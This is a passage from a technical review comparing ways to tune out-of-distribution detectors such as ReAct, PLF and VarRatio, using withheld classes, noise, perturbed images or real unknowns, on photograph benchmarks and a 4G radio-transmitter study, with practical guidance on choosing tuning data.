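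## How the tuned detectors compare with the alternatives

Tuning on withheld classes can take as much compute as dozens of full trainings. Tuning on images of random noise, or on ID images with small adversarial changes, takes almost none. A developer can make either kind of image in minutes and score it with the full network, without collecting any OOD data. Mondal and colleagues compared the three methods on photographs. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi later compared SHOT with tuning on real unknown radio signals.

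### Noise images and perturbed images

The developer makes a noise image by drawing each pixel value independently from a normal distribution. Sun and colleagues used such images to choose ReAct's ceiling, after checking that noise produces the same kind of feature spikes as unfamiliar photographs. They picked the 90th percentile from seven candidates, and it was also the best of the seven on their real OOD test sets.

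Noise is an extreme kind of far-OOD input because it has none of the edges, fur or background in a picture of an unfamiliar animal. Parameters tuned on noise may therefore miss the unfamiliar inputs that a detector receives in use.

The adversarial method starts from an ID image $x$ with label $y$ and applies the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\big)$$

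Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss. Its gradient shows whether raising each pixel value would raise the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every value moves by the same amount $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a pixel value of 0.50 becomes 0.51 if its gradient is positive and 0.49 if it is negative.

This method assumes that unknown inputs lie in sparsely populated regions close to the in-distribution data, and that perturbing an image moves it into such a region. But a perturbed image of a deer still shows a deer, so the search favors parameters that flag known objects with altered pixels. Under the OpenOOD convention, flagging these images is a mistake.

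Each substitute also has its own parameter. For noise it is the standard deviation $\sigma$. Mondal and colleagues tried 32, 64 and 128 around a mean of 128, and clipped the results to 0–255. At the highest setting, clipping sets about a third of the values to 0 or 255. For perturbed images it is $\epsilon$, and they tried 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest setting changes each value by about one brightness level out of 255, too little to notice, and the largest changes it by about 25, which is plainly visible.

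Mondal and colleagues chose $\sigma$ and $\epsilon$ by the same rule they used for $M$, the number of withheld classes, so the choice has the same bias towards easy tasks. They say that results varied significantly with the noise level, but they do not report which levels the rule selected. Both substitutes might do better than the published figures with another setting, although a developer without OOD data could not find it.

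### Results on photographs

The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over all the OOD test sets in each benchmark. Each cell lists three results, from tuning on noise, on perturbed images and on withheld classes, in that order.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 89.3 / 89.0 / 89.8 | 76.8 / 79.2 / 80.7 | 88.0 / 87.5 / 87.5 | 87.2 / 85.0 / 86.6 | 79.8 / 81.8 / 81.5 |
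| ASH | 77.9 / 81.0 / 79.8 | 79.1 / 79.2 / 79.0 | 87.2 / 89.4 / 88.4 | 87.6 / 88.6 / 88.4 | 83.0 / 82.4 / 82.7 |
| KNN | 92.0 / 92.0 / 92.0 | 81.5 / 81.5 / 81.6 | 87.7 / 88.3 / 87.5 | 71.4 / 82.6 / 82.6 | 71.0 / 71.0 / 71.3 |
| VRA | 74.5 / 89.0 / 89.8 | 68.7 / 79.1 / 80.8 | 86.1 / 87.7 / 88.5 | 82.3 / 83.2 / 85.2 | 81.0 / 80.4 / 81.1 |
| PLF | 86.0 / 87.6 / 89.3 | 67.6 / 80.1 / 80.9 | 81.5 / 80.3 / 87.1 | 84.5 / 84.2 / 86.4 | 80.0 / 77.8 / 80.8 |

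Tuning on withheld classes gave the best results for both VRA (three parameters) and PLF (seven parameters) on all five benchmarks. On the two CIFAR benchmarks, which have six OOD test sets each, it gave both detectors their highest AUROC on 10 of the 12 pairings of benchmark and test set.

Tuning on withheld classes has a larger advantage over tuning on noise than over tuning on perturbed images. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and the handwritten digits of MNIST as OOD data, PLF had an AUROC of 51.75% (plus or minus 7.18) after tuning on noise, which is hardly better than chance. It reached 76.61% (3.65) with perturbed images and 78.71% (1.70) with withheld classes. On the CIFAR averages, withheld classes beat perturbed images by only 0.8 to 1.8 points for these two detectors.

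KNN also did best when tuned on withheld classes on 10 of the 12 CIFAR pairings, but that count overstates the advantage, because the six wins on CIFAR-10 are all by 0.05 to 0.07 points, less than the standard deviation of each result. ReAct did best this way on 9 of the 12 CIFAR pairings but only 4 of 15 on the ImageNet benchmarks.

Tuning ASH on withheld classes gave the best result in 4 of 12 comparisons on CIFAR and none of 15 on ImageNet. Tuning it on perturbed images worked better than withheld classes on five of the six CIFAR-10 test sets. On house numbers, for example, perturbed images gave 80.98% (3.03) and withheld classes gave 76.28% (6.71). Perturbed images also gave the best result on every ImageNet-200 test set. On MobileNet-v2, noise was best on all five test sets, by at most 0.6 points.

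Mondal and colleagues write that withheld classes gave PLF the best AUROC on all five ImageNet-1K test sets with a ResNet-50, but their table shows this for only three. Noise gave a higher AUROC on Textures (95.36% against 90.28%) and a very slightly higher one on OpenImage-O. The table also undercounts the wins for withheld classes with KNN on MobileNet-v2. It lists one, but the AUROC values show three.

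PLF's loss on Textures fits a wider pattern. On the ResNet-50, tuning PLF on noise instead of withheld classes raised its far-OOD average from 91.9% to 93.4% but lowered its near-OOD average from 78.1% to 71.2%. A texture image such as a close-up of cracked paint contains no object, and in that respect it is more like noise than like an unfamiliar animal. A developer could try mixing noise images into the withheld classes, though Mondal and colleagues did not test this.

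PLF gained the most from better tuning data, but it did not become the best detector. With all three tuned on withheld classes, the average AUROC over the five benchmarks was 85.2% for ReAct, 85.1% for VRA and 84.9% for PLF. ReAct is also much easier to tune.

### Why more parameters make the tuning data matter more

Suppose, using invented numbers, that noise images produce an unusual number of feature values between 0.3 and 0.5, while unfamiliar photographs produce spikes above 2. PLF could push down the values between 0.3 and 0.5 and leave the spikes unchanged. It would then detect noise almost perfectly but miss the photographs. ReAct cannot make this mistake because it can only clip high values, so the worst it can do is set the ceiling at a bad level.

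The results roughly fit this reasoning. Averaged over the five benchmarks, tuning on withheld classes instead of perturbed images changed performance by −0.5 points for ASH, −0.1 for KNN and +0.7 for ReAct, compared with +1.2 for VRA and +2.9 for PLF.

There are exceptions. On CIFAR-10, tuning on noise hurt VRA more than it hurt PLF, although VRA has fewer parameters. KNN has only one parameter, but on the ResNet-50 its AUROC on iNaturalist was 63.79% after tuning on noise and 85.99% after tuning on withheld classes. A likely reason is that noise was so easy to detect that many values of $k$ scored almost the same, so the choice among them was left to chance.

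An independent study from October 2026, *Dataset identity, not novelty*, suggests that the number of parameters only partly explains how well tuned detectors work on new datasets. Lee and Kang (2026) fitted detectors on real OOD data, then tested them on new images from the same OOD datasets and on a dataset left out of the fit. Among detectors that combined the same 13 measurements of each image, increasing the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000 barely changed the average AUROC on left-out datasets (90.15% to 89.81%).

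Changing the measurements had a far larger effect. The original 13, such as the distance to the nearest class, do not identify which class an image is near. With them, AUROC was 1.9 points lower on a left-out dataset than on a familiar one. With 13 random combinations of the network's features, which can identify the class, the gap was 10.9 points. The detector fitted to these combinations had learned to recognise a particular OOD dataset by the classes it resembled. A detector that weights each feature separately is therefore probably riskier to tune on a single source than PLF, which treats every feature alike.

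### Detectors that need no tuning

Mondal and colleagues left the plain energy score out of their comparison, but Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes it. Averaged over the same test sets, the score's AUROC was 90.0% on CIFAR-10, 80.2% on CIFAR-100, 87.5% on ImageNet-200 and 84.0% on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50.

On CIFAR-10, none of the four energy-based detectors matched that score after tuning on withheld classes. On CIFAR-100, the best of them, PLF, gained 0.8 points, which is a small improvement for training fifty or eighty variants. The case for tuning is stronger on ImageNet-1K, where all four improved on plain energy, VRA by 1.2 points and ASH by 4.4.

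Lee and Kang tried the withheld-class method on a different kind of detector. It measures the squared Mahalanobis distance $d_c$ from an image to the centre of each class $c$, and scores the image by the smallest distance minus a constant times the variance of the distances. A familiar image should be close to one class and far from most others, which gives a small minimum and a large variance. The constant needs tuning. They compared the result with a score of their own, VarRatio, which avoids the constant by taking a ratio:

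$$S(x) = \log \min_c d_c - \log \text{Var}_c(d_c)$$

On CIFAR-100, tuning the constant on withheld classes gave a lower AUROC than VarRatio, and the selected value varied about tenfold between class splits.

This is a reason for caution about using few draws, but it is weaker evidence against tuning on withheld classes than it may seem. Tuning the constant on OpenOOD's real images also fell just short of VarRatio, at 80.74% against 80.84%, so no tuning data would have helped much here. A tenfold change in the constant may matter little if AUROC is nearly flat over that range. Lee and Kang do not report how far tuning on withheld classes fell short or how many splits they used.

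Their other results suggest that the choice of detector can matter more than its tuning. They gave ReAct an unfair advantage by choosing its ceiling on the test sets, but it still averaged only 82.2% across eleven ImageNet networks, compared with 75.8% for plain energy and 89.1% for VarRatio. On a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe, plain energy scored 52.5%, close to chance, and ReAct's best ceiling raised that only to 54.3%, while VarRatio reached 87.8%. But on near-OOD with CIFAR-100, VarRatio averaged 76.5%, behind both ReAct and plain energy.

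*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark built from ImageNet's own validation images, gives similar results. Among 21 detectors, those that reshape features or weights were the weakest group, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance was always the best or within 2.3 points of the best. The task remains hard for all of them, as the lowest FPR95 for any pairing of detector and network was 64.4%. Before training variants to tune ReAct or PLF, a developer should check whether an untuned distance score already does better on the same network.

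### Masking a class instead of withholding it

A developer can also imitate a missing class by hiding its logit. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) do this in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* to tune FOLD, a detector that measures how sharply the energy curves as the features change. Before computing the score, FOLD divides the features by their length raised to a power $\alpha$, its only parameter. The best $\alpha$ is near 1 on CIFAR-10 and near 0.2 on ImageNet.

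For each reserved ID image, the automatic version sets the logit of the correct class to minus infinity and treats the result as an OOD example. It then picks the $\alpha$ that best separates the masked versions from the originals. This requires no training but may make the tuning task too easy.

Compared with FOLD at a fixed $\alpha$, automatic tuning made no difference on CIFAR-10 and lowered AUROC by 0.3 points on ImageNet-200, 1.4 on ImageNet-1K and 2.2 on CIFAR-100. When Park and colleagues added ReAct's clipping, the drop on ImageNet-1K grew to 4.2 points. Masking is therefore a usable shortcut only on some datasets. Park and colleagues did not compare masking with retraining, so it is unknown how much of the drop retrained variants would recover.

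### An unknown radio transmitter

Mondal and Sundaramoorthi's radio study tested detectors on only one kind of unknown, compared with many in the photographic benchmarks, but the researchers could tune on examples of that unknown. They used recordings of 4G signals from four base stations in Salt Lake City, made on two days with a fixed receiver. Each station contributed about 51,755 short slices of signal on the first day and 10,351 on the second.

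Three stations supplied the six known classes, and the fourth was the unknown. The classifier was a ResNet-18 adapted to signals, whose input was a slice of 512 samples. They compared SHOT, using six variants, with tuning on real slices from the unknown station in three scenarios:

- In scenario A, the real tuning data came from the unknown station's first day and the test data from its second.
- In scenario B, the days were reversed.
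- In scenario C, they drew between 0.1% and 30% of the station's slices from both days for tuning and tested on the rest.

SHOT used no signals from the unknown station in any scenario. These are the AUROC values for A and B:

| Detector | A: real slices | A: SHOT | B: real slices | B: SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.534 | 0.497 | 0.876 | 0.931 |
| VRA | 0.706 | 0.696 | 0.866 | 0.950 |
| PLF | 0.757 | 0.758 | 0.450 | 0.932 |

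In scenario A, SHOT and real data performed about equally, but neither worked well. ReAct was at chance with both. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi suggest that the second day's signals produce features that overlap with those of the known stations, in which case no choice of parameters would help much.

In Scenario B, PLF scored 0.450, worse than chance, when it was tuned on more than 10,000 slices from the right station but the wrong day. With SHOT it scored 0.932. Tuning on the wrong day lowered the scores of ReAct and VRA far less. PLF's seven parameters gave the search enough freedom to fit the second day's signals in a way that did not work for the first day's.

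In scenario C, where the real slices covered both days, tuning on real data worked better than SHOT. PLF scored 0.935 when tuned on 30% of the station's slices and 0.902 with SHOT. The share of wrongly ordered pairs was therefore 9.8% with SHOT, up from 6.5%, though Mondal and Sundaramoorthi call the difference marginal. ReAct's score fell less, from 0.874 to 0.858.

Scenario C adds no new evidence about SHOT itself, because it tests the same tuned detector on the same slices as A and B. About five sixths of those slices came from the first day, and weighting PLF's two scores accordingly gives $\tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.932 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.758 = 0.903$, almost exactly the published figure. The same check fails for FPR95, where the weighted average is about 0.24 but the published value is 0.326. These values would match if FPR95 meant the share of unknown signals accepted, so the study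 probably uses the opposite definition, the share of known signals flagged.

The most important limit on the study's size is that it has only one unknown station. Using each of the four stations as the unknown in turn would have given four results instead of one. The withheld classes also imitate an unknown station imperfectly, because each is one station on one day, and the same station may remain in training on the other day. Withholding both days of a station would imitate a new transmitter properly, but would allow only three draws.

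The radio evaluation also lacks simpler comparisons. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi describe noise and adversarial tuning but did not run either on the radio data, and they give no result for plain energy. The only alternative they tested without OOD data was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct known signals and flags signals it reconstructs badly. It scored 0.467, but because it is a different kind of detector, that poor result tells us little about how much SHOT's tuning contributed.

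### Which tuning data to use

The choice depends mainly on what the unknowns will probably be and whether any are available. These pairings follow from the results so far, though nobody has tested the whole scheme:

| Situation | Tuning data | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| New classes of the same general kind are likely, and there is compute for about ten variants | withheld classes | ReAct first, then VRA or PLF if they do clearly better on separate tests |
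| There is compute for only one training | perturbed images | ReAct, ASH or KNN |
| Most unknowns will be blank, corrupted or meaningless inputs | noise, plus real examples of such faults | ReAct |
| Real unknowns are available from one source or one day | the real sample, checked against withheld classes | a detector with one parameter |
| Real unknowns are available from several sources | the real sample, with one source kept for testing | any |
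| None of these is practical | none | plain energy or a distance score such as VarRatio |

A small real sample can be more useful than many variants if it covers the conditions of use. In the radio study, PLF scored 0.896 when tuned on 0.1% of the unknown station's data (about 62 slices), almost the same as with SHOT. With 1% (about 620 slices) it scored 0.918, higher than with SHOT, and going beyond 10% improved it little. These slices came from the same transmitter and the same days as the test data, so a sample from other transmitters would be less useful.

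Coverage matters more than size in tuning data. PLF did far better with the 62 slices from both days than with the 10,351 from the wrong day. Lee and Kang found something similar on CIFAR-100. When they fitted one of their detectors on five OOD datasets instead of one, its AUROC on datasets outside the fit rose from 76.4% to 80.0%. For a tuning set of 100 pictures, ten from each of ten places are probably better than 100 from one place.

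Tuning a single parameter is safer when only one source is available. Lee and Kang tuned their one constant on the OOD dataset that OpenOOD designates for tuning, and it performed as well as when they tuned it on the other datasets. Fits with more free parameters did better on the dataset used for tuning but lost much of that gain on new ones.

The sample also has to be large enough to distinguish the candidate settings. With 60 independent OOD inputs and an AUROC of about 90%, the standard error is roughly 2.5 points. Comparing settings on the same inputs cancels part of this error, but not enough to detect a difference of half a point. A sample that small can rule out a disastrous setting, such as PLF's in scenario B, so it is better to use it for that check and tune on withheld classes.

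Someone should check the sample for known classes before using it. According to *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, cleaning eleven OOD datasets lowered average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%, presumably because some of the images meant to be unknown showed known classes.

Unknown inputs can be collected without being labelled. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for plant diseases, treats training on labelled OOD data as an approximate upper bound. It describes a more realistic resource, the unlabelled mixture of known and unknown inputs that builds up in any deployed system. It uses such data to test a method that Katz-Samuels and colleagues introduced in 2022, which trains a detector to flag as much of the mixture as possible while limiting false alarms on known inputs.

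A developer can tune a detector's parameters on the same principle. For each candidate, set the threshold to accept 95% of reserved ID inputs, then count how much of the unlabelled stream the detector flags. If a share $\pi$ of the stream is unknown and the detector catches a share $r$ of the unknowns, it flags

$$0.05\,(1-\pi) + \pi r$$

Since $\pi$ is the same for every candidate, the candidate that flags the most inputs also catches the most unknowns. If 10% of the stream is unknown, a setting that catches 60% of the unknowns flags 10.5% of the stream, and one that catches 80% flags 12.5%. Ten thousand inputs are enough to detect that difference. If only 1% is unknown, the difference shrinks to 0.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

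The calculation assumes that known inputs in the stream look like the reserved ones. If the camera has since become dirty, the candidate that flags the most inputs may be the one most sensitive to dirt. Looking at a few dozen flagged inputs is a quick way to check for this.
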